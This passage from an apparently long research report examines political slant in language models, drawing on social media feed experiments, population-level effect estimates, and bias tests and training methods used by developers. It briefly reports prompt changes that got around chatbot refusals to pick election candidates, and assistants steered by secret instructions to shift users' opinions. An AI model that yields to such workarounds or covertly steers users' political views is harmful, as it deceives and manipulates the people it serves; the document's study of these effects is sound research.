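Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models degrade less than one when trained on their collective output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own portion. Each copy then wrote continuations of passages from that portion. The researchers pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds.

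The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text, and they always tested on human-written text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely next words.

A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best in both model families tested. With a larger version of one model, the group of 16 did best. Replacing 10 percent of the AI text with human text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed its gap with the groups, but the groups still did better over longer periods.

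These results are good evidence that mixing outputs can slow model collapse in a closed system, but weak evidence about society. The main experiments used models with about 125 million parameters, far smaller than commercial models, and after the first round at least 90 percent of the training text came from AI. Most web pages still contain no AI text, so any real decline should be much slower. Perplexity doesn't measure political slant or what people believe, and the experiments included no readers who could check other sources or correct mistakes.

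Dividing the data also gave each model less to train on. Hodel and West attribute part of the benefit to this, since training on less bad text does less damage, but their further tests suggest that it can't explain the whole effect. They measure diversity by counting models, which treats every model as completely distinct. Commercial models learn from much of the same web text and often make the same mistakes, so 16 of them might provide much less variety than 16 distinct models would.

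## What experiments on social media algorithms show

A model's default slant comes from choices that users can't see, and it reaches everyone who uses the model. Social media feeds are similar, because a company's software picks a few posts out of thousands by a rule that users rarely know, and millions of people read what it picks. Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of users to different rules for weeks or months, then asked them about politics. These trials are the best evidence on whether a hidden, widely shared selection rule changes political beliefs.

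### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed reorders those posts and adds others, based on how the user is likely to respond. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023. As Li and Gao (2026) explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the software gives each post

score = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

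where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of a response such as a reply, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that response. A reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 2 percent chance of replying to an angry post, a 1 percent chance of reposting it and a 10 percent chance of liking it. Its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A pleasant post with chances of 0.5, 3 and 20 percent scores only 0.20, although the user is twice as likely to like it.

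This formula does not refer to politics, but it will favour one side if that side's posts draw more replies. The effect can also change suddenly. In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5. With the other two weights unchanged, the two invented posts would score almost the same (0.160 and 0.155).

### The amplification ratio

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of its users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared them with another random 4 percent who had the algorithmic feed. For any set of posts, they calculated

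amplification ratio = (share of algorithmic-feed users who saw the posts / share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1.

If 30 percent of users with the algorithmic feed saw a party's posts and 20 percent of those with the chronological feed did, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 − 1 = 50 percent. Zero means the algorithm made no difference to the share of users who saw the posts.

The researchers measured amplification for 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals) and Britain (176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour). In Germany, the difference was not significant. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties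 less than mainstream ones.

Individual politicians' ratios had no significant association with their party, which seems to contradict the party results. The explanation may be that politicians share audiences. Suppose two politicians from the same party both reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and each reaches 200 on the algorithmic one. Each has a ratio of 100 percent. If the algorithm shows both to the same 200 people, the party's ratio is also 100 percent. If it instead adds a different 100 people to each politician's audience, the party reaches 300 people and its ratio is 200 percent.

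The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it reflects whom people follow and favours accounts that post often. Users with the chronological feed also saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the algorithm's effect. Other studies define amplification differently. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), for example, compares what left-leaning or right-leaning accounts see with what politically balanced accounts see, so its ratios aren't comparable with those of Huszár and colleagues.

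The platform's rightward tilt continued after Elon Musk bought it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility in real users' feeds in February 2023. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had language models run 1,120 accounts with different political personas just after the 2024 US election. They found a similar pattern, with X amplifying right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning personas. None of these studies measured what people believed.

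### Changing what Facebook users saw

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run several trials that measured beliefs. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. The trial included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

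People with the new feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in polarisation on issues or in affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

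In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) adjusted Facebook's algorithm to show people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 users, such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what people saw. Posts from sources with opposing politics rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because many of the replacement posts came from sources without a clear political lean.

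None of the eight main attitude measures, which included ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

People's exposure to political posts changed less than these percentages suggest. A typical participant went from seeing 143 like-minded posts a day to 92, but politics made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. If the same share of the 51 missing posts was political, people saw three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day.

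The trial is also better evidence about personalisation than about a slant shared by all users. In the earlier formula for a personalised answer, *m* + *p* × *u*, Nyhan and colleagues reduced *p*, the part that differs between liberals and conservatives, whereas a model's default slant is *m*.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested a feed that leans the same way for many users. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

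Turning the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved them by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarisation. The table gives the results for three of the opinions.

| Feed before the trial | Feed during the trial | Prioritised Republican issues | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
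|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only the people who began and stayed on the chronological feed stand out from the other three groups, which had all recently used the algorithm and look much alike. This pattern would appear if the algorithm changed opinions early and the change lasted. But people had chosen their starting feed, so only comparisons between people who started with the same feed are randomized. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and they may have differed in ways the survey missed.

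The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. Equal and opposite effects would add up to about zero, but these add up to 0.14. The published intervals and *p*-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum.

Gauthier and colleagues favor the explanation that the algorithm changed whom people followed. At the end of the experiment, 11.7 percent of people who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off did not make people unfollow these accounts, so posts from them kept appearing.

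The algorithm also changed which kinds of sources people saw. News outlets supplied 26.7 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 percent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) likewise found that news outlets were much more prominent in Twitter's chronological feed.

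The increase in conservative posts doesn't by itself explain who changed their mind. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, but their opinions hardly moved. The share rose less among Republicans and independents, from 52.4 to 54.2 percent, yet they seem to account for the whole effect. They may have been more receptive to conservative posts, or activists may persuade people more than news outlets do. The sample was too small to test these differences reliably, since only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed.

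### What TikTok recommended

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so its users have less control over what they see. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

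Across more than 280,000 recommendations, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. Differences in likes, comments, shares and follower numbers did not explain the gap.

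The available videos could still partly explain the unequal exposure. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that its Republican training videos came more often from independent creators, and its Democratic ones from officeholders. TikTok's algorithm may have responded to that difference as well as to party. The accounts were also only a week old and had no opinions to measure. The study is therefore good evidence of unequal exposure, but it does not estimate persuasion.

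### Why the results differ

The results of the trials on Facebook and X conflict less than they appear to. The Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to a chronological feed had already used the algorithmic one, perhaps for years, and their opinions did not change. Nor did the opinions of X users who made the same switch. The opposite switch, from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, did have an effect on X, but Meta's researchers never tested it. Both projects found no change in affective polarisation. The effects on X were on views about recent events and policy priorities, which are probably less fixed than party loyalty.

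The platforms also differ in how much political material they carry. About half the posts in the X sample were political, compared with about 7 percent on Facebook, so the same change in a ranking rule will affect many more political posts on X. The effect also depends on what the rule favours. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down X's feed did change affective polarisation.

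Meta's trials lasted longer than the one on X and found less of an effect, so length alone can't explain the difference. But three months is short compared with years of earlier use, and none of these trials followed people who were new to social media.

All of them could also have missed effects that pass from person to person. When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends keep theirs. Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by *d*, and the person also moves by a fraction *w* of their friends' average shift. A trial that changes only a few people's feeds measures *d*. If everyone's feed changes, each person's total shift *x* satisfies *x* = *d* + *wx*, so

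*x* = *d* / (1 − *w*).

With invented values of *d* = 0.05 standard deviations and *w* = 0.3, the full effect is 0.07. The correction could also reduce the effect. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which people move away from views they dislike, as well as models in which they move closer together. If *w* were −0.3, the full effect would be 0.04.

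### What carries over to language models

Some of these lessons apply directly to foundation models. A large change in what people see can leave their attitudes almost unchanged, so auditing a model's answers can't replace measuring what its users believe. A feed's effect also depends more on how it differs from the alternative than on its overall political mix. X's algorithmic feed moved people to the right of where the chronological feed left them, even though it contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Opinions also seem to move most easily when people haven't settled them, as with the little-known events in the history experiment.

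People request a language model's answers, unlike the posts in a feed. In an earlier version of their study *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct control, such as picking the next YouTube video, from indirect control, where users can only influence a feed by reacting to it. Chatbot users have even more direct control, because they choose the subject. A feed can show politics to people who never asked for it. People encounter a model's slant less often, but they do so when they want to know the answer. Search engines may be a closer comparison to language models, and Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the order of search results can influence political beliefs.

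People also read an assistant's answer as information. A post on X shows its author's name, and a reader who recognises the author as a conservative activist can discount the message. An assistant combines several sources in one impersonal voice, which may make a slant harder to notice. The feed trials didn't test this effect, so their results could understate how persuasive a slanted answer is.

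The effect on X lasted through the accounts that users followed, and chatbots have only a weak equivalent of following. If OpenAI corrected a slant in ChatGPT's model, most new answers would change at once. Answers influenced by stored memories might not, because those memories can keep affecting which sources the assistant chooses.

People seldom see their friends' chatbot answers, whereas likes and reposts help a popular post spread. The indirect effect, *w* in the formula, is therefore probably smaller for private answers than for posts. But privacy also means that nobody else can point out what an answer left out.

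## Estimating the effect on a whole population

Persuasion experiments and feed trials measure how far opinions move when researchers control what people see. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people get political information from AI, what they would have read instead and how quickly any change fades. Researchers have only rough estimates of these factors, but multiplying the estimates together shows what size of effect is plausible and which unknown matters most.

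### How many people AI reaches

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports 8 percent, from a mid-October Pew survey of 5,273 adults. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites the 40 percent estimate, which comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

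Much of the gap probably comes from what the surveys counted. Pew counted people using a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections. The Princeton project describes the 40 percent as adults who have used AI for election-related information, which could include earlier elections and products other than chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, also asked a broad question and got a high figure. About 56 percent said they never use chatbots for information about politics, which leaves about 44 percent who do. The poll asked people why they use chatbots this way and listed "never" among the answers, so some people who never do may have picked a reason instead.

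The share of people counted as AI users also depends on how often they must use it to qualify. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16 percent did so rarely. Counting the rare users raises the share from 9 to 25 percent. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 11 percent of adults get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, and 22 percent at least once a week.

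AI search summaries reach more people than chatbots do. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans said they see these summaries at least sometimes. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 60 percent said they read them and 10 percent were not sure. Some people may not notice that they are reading AI text; the newsletter post *voters are using ai to fact check* warns that they will "just think they Googled something". The survey figures cover summaries on every subject, but Xu and colleagues found that Google showed one for only 7.5 percent of political searches. The share of people who read AI summaries about politics is therefore probably well below 60 percent.

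Reaching someone once is also different from informing them regularly. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler in which political questions made up between 5 and 18 percent of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Most asked for facts, such as the date of an election, which leave little room for a slant. But of the adults in Pew's October survey who used chatbots for election information, 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is about 3 percent of all adults.

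All these surveys cover the United States, so an estimate for another country would need its own figures.

### A simple estimate

A rough estimate is

population shift = share of people reached × average shift among them × share of the shift that lasts.

The average shift has to be relative to whatever people would otherwise have read. In the history experiment by Shu and colleagues, readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.10 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than readers of Wikipedia. Suppose half of that lasts, which is roughly what researchers found three weeks to a month after conversations with steered models. If AI reaches 8 percent of people, the population shifts by

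0.08 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.004 points.

If AI reaches 40 percent of the population, the average shifts by 0.02 points, as if one person in 50 had moved by a full point. Even if AI reached everyone, the average would shift by only 0.05 points.

The table adds a zero case and a high case. The zero case uses the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which unsteered models had no detectable effect. The high case uses the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found with models trying to persuade, which was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. That equals about 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is four points wide.

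| Case | Shift among people reached | Population shift at 8% reach | Population shift at 40% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: unsteered conversations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle: default history summaries | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| High: steered persuasion | 0.38 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

The high case would require everyone reached to spend about nine minutes discussing the same issue with a model that was trying to persuade them, and all the models to argue for the same side. That makes it an unrealistic forecast for an inherited slant. It is closer to what companies might achieve if they deliberately steered their products.

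Most of the uncertainty in the middle case comes from the experiment behind it. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.19 points, a 27-fold range, while the two figures for reach differ by a factor of five. Better measurements of how unsteered models affect beliefs would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey of how many people use them.

The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues provides a partial check, because its result already reflects how rarely a political subject comes up in ordinary use. The assistant with secret instructions moved its users' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, so if all of them had such an assistant, and it pushed them all the same way, the population would shift by

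0.49 × 0.034 ≈ 0.017 standard deviations.

That is about 0.012 points on the history experiment's scale, which falls between the two results for the middle case. A default slant is probably weaker than that, so the lower part of the range seems more likely.

### How repeated exposure could add up

Someone who uses an assistant regularly may encounter the same slant again before the first effect has faded. Suppose a share *k* of the existing shift survives each month, and each month's answers add *d*. After *n* months, the total is

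*d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹*d* = *d* × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*).

As the months pass, *k*ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches *d*/(1 − *k*), a limit that depends heavily on *k*. With *d* = 0.01 points and *k* = 0.9, the limit is 0.10 points.

| Share surviving each month (*k*) | Limit when *d* = 0.01 | Months to reach 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.017 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.033 | 7 |
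| 0.9 | 0.10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 230 |

No study seems to have measured *k* for ordinary use of an unsteered model. The experiments with steered models give some idea. In the longest follow-up, 14 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months, which implies an average *k* between 0.67 and 0.82. The limit would then be 0.03 to 0.06 points among regular users, or 0.01 to 0.02 points across the population if they made up 40 percent of it. (The earlier allowance for fading no longer applies, because *k* already includes it.)

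The formula could underestimate or overestimate the effect. The experiments suggest that fading slows over time, so a single value of *k* is only an approximation. If a tenth of each month's addition were permanent, that part alone would grow by 0.001 points a month, reaching 0.06 points after five years and continuing to rise. But *d* probably shrinks with repetition, because someone who has already absorbed a framing of an issue has less to learn from seeing it again.

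### What the arithmetic leaves out

The estimate can have the wrong sign if AI replaces something other than Wikipedia. Suppose half the users would have read Wikipedia, and AI leaves them 0.10 points further left than Wikipedia would have. The other half would have read a partisan site, and AI leaves them 0.20 points further right than that site would have (the figures for the partisan site are invented). The average shift is then 0.05 points to the right, even though the model leans left. Some people would have read nothing, and the history experiment doesn't show what AI does to their opinions.

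Multiplying averages also assumes that the people AI reaches are as easy to persuade as everyone else. Suppose AI would move half the population by 0.20 points and the other half not at all. If it reaches 40 percent of each half, the immediate average shift is 0.04 points. If it reaches the same number of people but all of them are in the persuadable half, the shift is 0.08 points. The people AI reaches do differ from others in age. In Pew's October survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults.

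A small average shift can matter in a close vote. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues can't rule out a shift of about 1.4 percentage points in support for a policy among people who talk to an unsteered model. If 40 percent of voters had such a conversation and half the shift lasted, support would change by

0.40 × 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.28 percentage points.

That would change a referendum result from 50.2 percent in favour to 49.9 percent. With 8 percent reach, the change would be 0.06 percentage points. These figures are near the top of what the experiment allows, so the true effect is probably smaller, and most votes are not that close.

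The effect may be larger on subjects that few people know about. A county ballot measure might get little news coverage, so more voters may ask an assistant about it, and they would have fewer existing opinions to weigh against the answer. The share of voters who ask and the average change in their views could then both exceed the national averages. This could change the result of the local vote while barely affecting a national estimate.

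Surveys of AI users also miss people whom AI reaches through someone else. If a teacher uses an assistant to prepare a lesson for 120 pupils, a survey of adults counts at most one user. A reporter who drafts a story with a model may have thousands of readers. Teachers and editors can pass a slant on to many people or correct it first, so they could make the total effect larger or smaller.

Competing sources limit the effect any one product can have. AP-NORC found that 42 percent of adults get information about the government every day from social media, 35 percent from national television networks and 11 percent from chatbots. To check whether news about the midterms is true, 4 percent go first to a chatbot and 37 percent to an internet search, which may itself show an AI summary. The estimate already reflects part of this competition, because people in the follow-up surveys had been seeing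 other news for weeks, so subtracting the full influence of other sources would count that part twice.

Distrust probably weakens the effect as well. In the same poll, 71 percent of adults said they trust information about the government from chatbots only a little or not at all, the highest figure for any of the 15 sources. But the poll includes many people who never use chatbots, and users presumably trust them more. Low trust also doesn't stop people from using a source. Only 12 percent have a lot of trust in social media for this information, but more people use it daily than any other source.

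### A study that could measure the long-run effect

A field experiment lasting about a year could measure both *d* and *k*. Researchers would randomly assign existing chatbot users to three groups. The first would use an assistant with the model's default slant. The second would use the same assistant after researchers had reduced its slant, and people from both parties would rate its answers to confirm the change. The researchers would pay the third group to avoid AI and rely on other sources.

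The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the slant. The difference between the first and third would show the effect of replacing other sources with AI, including any gain in knowledge. To see which subjects came up, researchers could record conversations with participants' consent, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did with a browser extension. Monthly surveys would cover many issues, including obscure local ones, and use graded scales that can detect small changes.

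To measure *k*, the researchers would move half of the first group to the less slanted assistant after six months and watch how quickly their opinions approached the second group's. Suppose the gap is 0.050 standard deviations at the switch. Six months later, about 0.027 would remain if *k* is 0.9 (0.050 × 0.9⁶), and less than 0.001 if *k* is 0.5. One month would be too short, because the gap would be 0.045 or 0.025, and the researchers would need far more people to tell those apart.

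Effects this small require a large sample. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent level, each group needs about

15.7 × (1 − *R*²) / *δ*²

people, where *R*² is the share of the variation in opinions that participants' earlier answers predict. If that share is three-quarters, detecting a gap of 0.027 takes about 5,400 people in each of the two groups compared. The whole experiment would need over 20,000, since the first group splits in two and some participants would drop out.

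An AI company could do much of this more cheaply. When it corrected a slant, it could leave a random 1 percent of accounts on the old version for several months, much as Twitter kept 1 percent of its users on the chronological feed. Independent researchers could then survey both groups. The experiment would still miss people who don't use AI themselves. To include some of them, researchers could randomly assign schools to give their teachers either the default assistant or the less slanted one, and then survey the pupils.

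Frequent model updates would complicate either version. If the default model changed halfway through the year, its slant might change too, and the researchers could mistake the effect of a weaker slant for fading opinions. They would have to keep the same model running throughout, which gives a cleaner measurement of an outdated model, or measure the slant again after every update.

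## Ways to reduce slant and who can apply them

A developer that corrects a slant in its model can reduce it in many products at once. Companies that build on the model have to work around the slant by changing the instructions or documents they give it, or by switching suppliers. Users control little beyond their own questions and settings. Governments can set conditions for everyone.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

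GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when researchers asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticised particular laws and movements instead. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train this kind of asymmetry out of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

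They first built a test from 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For each pair, they made 20 matching requests, including "Argue that gun control is good" and "Argue that Second Amendment rights are good". A second model then compared the rhetoric of the two answers and rated how helpful each was.

The training used about 1,000 other prompts. Half were requests to explain how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. A judge model scored each answer for helpfulness, with rewards from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

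The other half simply asked the model to describe a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge placed the new answer on a scale between them, and the reward was

reward = points for balance × points for usefulness.

| Answer | Balance | Usefulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the references, substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
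| Slightly slanted, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Midway, but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A useful answer with a slight slant therefore scores higher than a balanced one that avoids the question. This matters because a model can learn to be neutral by saying less, as Qwen2 did when Lai and colleagues trained it to reduce informational bias.

The model has the same target for both sides, so its answers to two opposing requests become more alike. Despite the method's name, the training never compares those answers with each other.

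| Model | Consistent rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with an even-handedness prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The improvement held with three other judge models, though the rhetoric score fell to 45.2 percent with the strictest. Training also moved the model's own policy preferences closer to the centre, though still left of it, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5.

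The second score, which Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency", is an average over single answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent, the same as one that gave each side half the help. The rhetoric score is better evidence of equal treatment.

It is unclear whether the training made the model worse at other tasks, such as mathematics, because the helpfulness gains were measured on political requests. The model also became more willing to write one-sided text for anyone who asks. No part of the reward directly checks facts. If one reference answer is accurate and the other misleading, the midpoint is partly misleading too. The judge's instructions do list false balance as a fault, which may limit this problem. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint is not always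 the consensus position, and that the model would inherit any asymmetry in the references.

A developer could instead add an instruction to the system prompt. Research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral in ways that more users trusted. The last two rows of the table suggest a trade-off, since Anthropic's prompt made Claude's rhetoric about 12 points more consistent but its answers less helpful by about the same amount.

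### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. In October 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. These results don't cover the GPT-6 models that OpenAI has released since.

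OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If 5 percent are political, the low end of the range that Nagler found in chatbot conversations, then less than 0.2 percent of political answers show bias. Yet the judges used by Aldahoul and colleagues labelled at least 19 percent of each model's answers to real political questions as not neutral. Much of the gap probably comes from OpenAI's definition of bias, since an answer can lean towards one side without showing any of OpenAI's five faults strongly enough for its grader to penalise.

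Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides alike in 95 percent of pairs, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The gain came from fairer treatment of requests for humorous stories and persuasive arguments.

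In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run news site tried 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic found them even-handed on 34 to 36. This is only a rough check, because even a perfect 36 would be consistent with a true rate of about 90 percent.

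A score near 100 percent also doesn't rule out a default slant. Most of Anthropic's requests name a side, so a model can score well by helping everyone equally and still lean left when a user asks an open question. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports a *Washington Post* test that used open questions. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

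The main objection to these tests is that each company decides what counts as balanced and then grades itself. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that OpenAI never defines bias and mainly targets certain behaviours. Brookings criticises both companies for a lack of transparency, but this applies more to OpenAI's test than to Anthropic's, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and Phan and colleagues were able to run the test themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent when they ran it but 39.3 percent for consistent rhetoric on their own test, so the choice of test matters more than who runs it.

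Using another company's model as the grader helps only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of Anthropic's pairs, more than human raters did (85 percent), but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

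Both tests also focus on American politics. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared about 148,000 texts by six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. The models were usually near the middle, except for Grok, which differed on migration, crime and gender. A Swedish builder and an American one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model is slanted.

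### What an application builder can test

A company that builds on a closed model can't inspect its training, but it can test the answers. It could begin with paired prompts based on what its own customers ask. A study assistant for schools might explain the case for a higher minimum wage and the case against it. People from both parties would then choose the better explanation without knowing what the test is for. If the left-wing request gets the better answer *L* times and the right-wing request *R* times, a simple check is

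*z* = (*L* − *R*) / √(*L* + *R*).

Suppose the builder tests 200 pairs, of which 156 are ties, 30 favour the left and 14 favour the right. Then *z* = 16 / √44 = 2.4. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2 or below −2. The sign of *z* shows which side gets the better answers, unlike a percentage of even-handed pairs. The builder should also test open questions, since paired prompts can miss a default lean.

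Comparing answers from a second model helps the builder find questions where the choice of supplier matters. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by the research studio Convovo, which made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. If the two models had agreed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because most models lean the same way on many issues.

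OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the API, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps did refuse the question, but that simple changes to the prompt got around the refusals. The objection is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, but it makes the result more relevant to builders, whose products run on the API and may lack the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its own app.

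The builder also has to test the finished product, with its search tool, instructions and memory switched on. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. Brookings found that the only sources it cited were a handful of conservative outlets, yet its answers to two political quizzes came out left of centre. Someone who checked only the sources would have misjudged the answers. Gab, another conservative platform, seems to have fine-tuned its chatbot, Arya. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but when the researchers asked each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5 percent of the questions.

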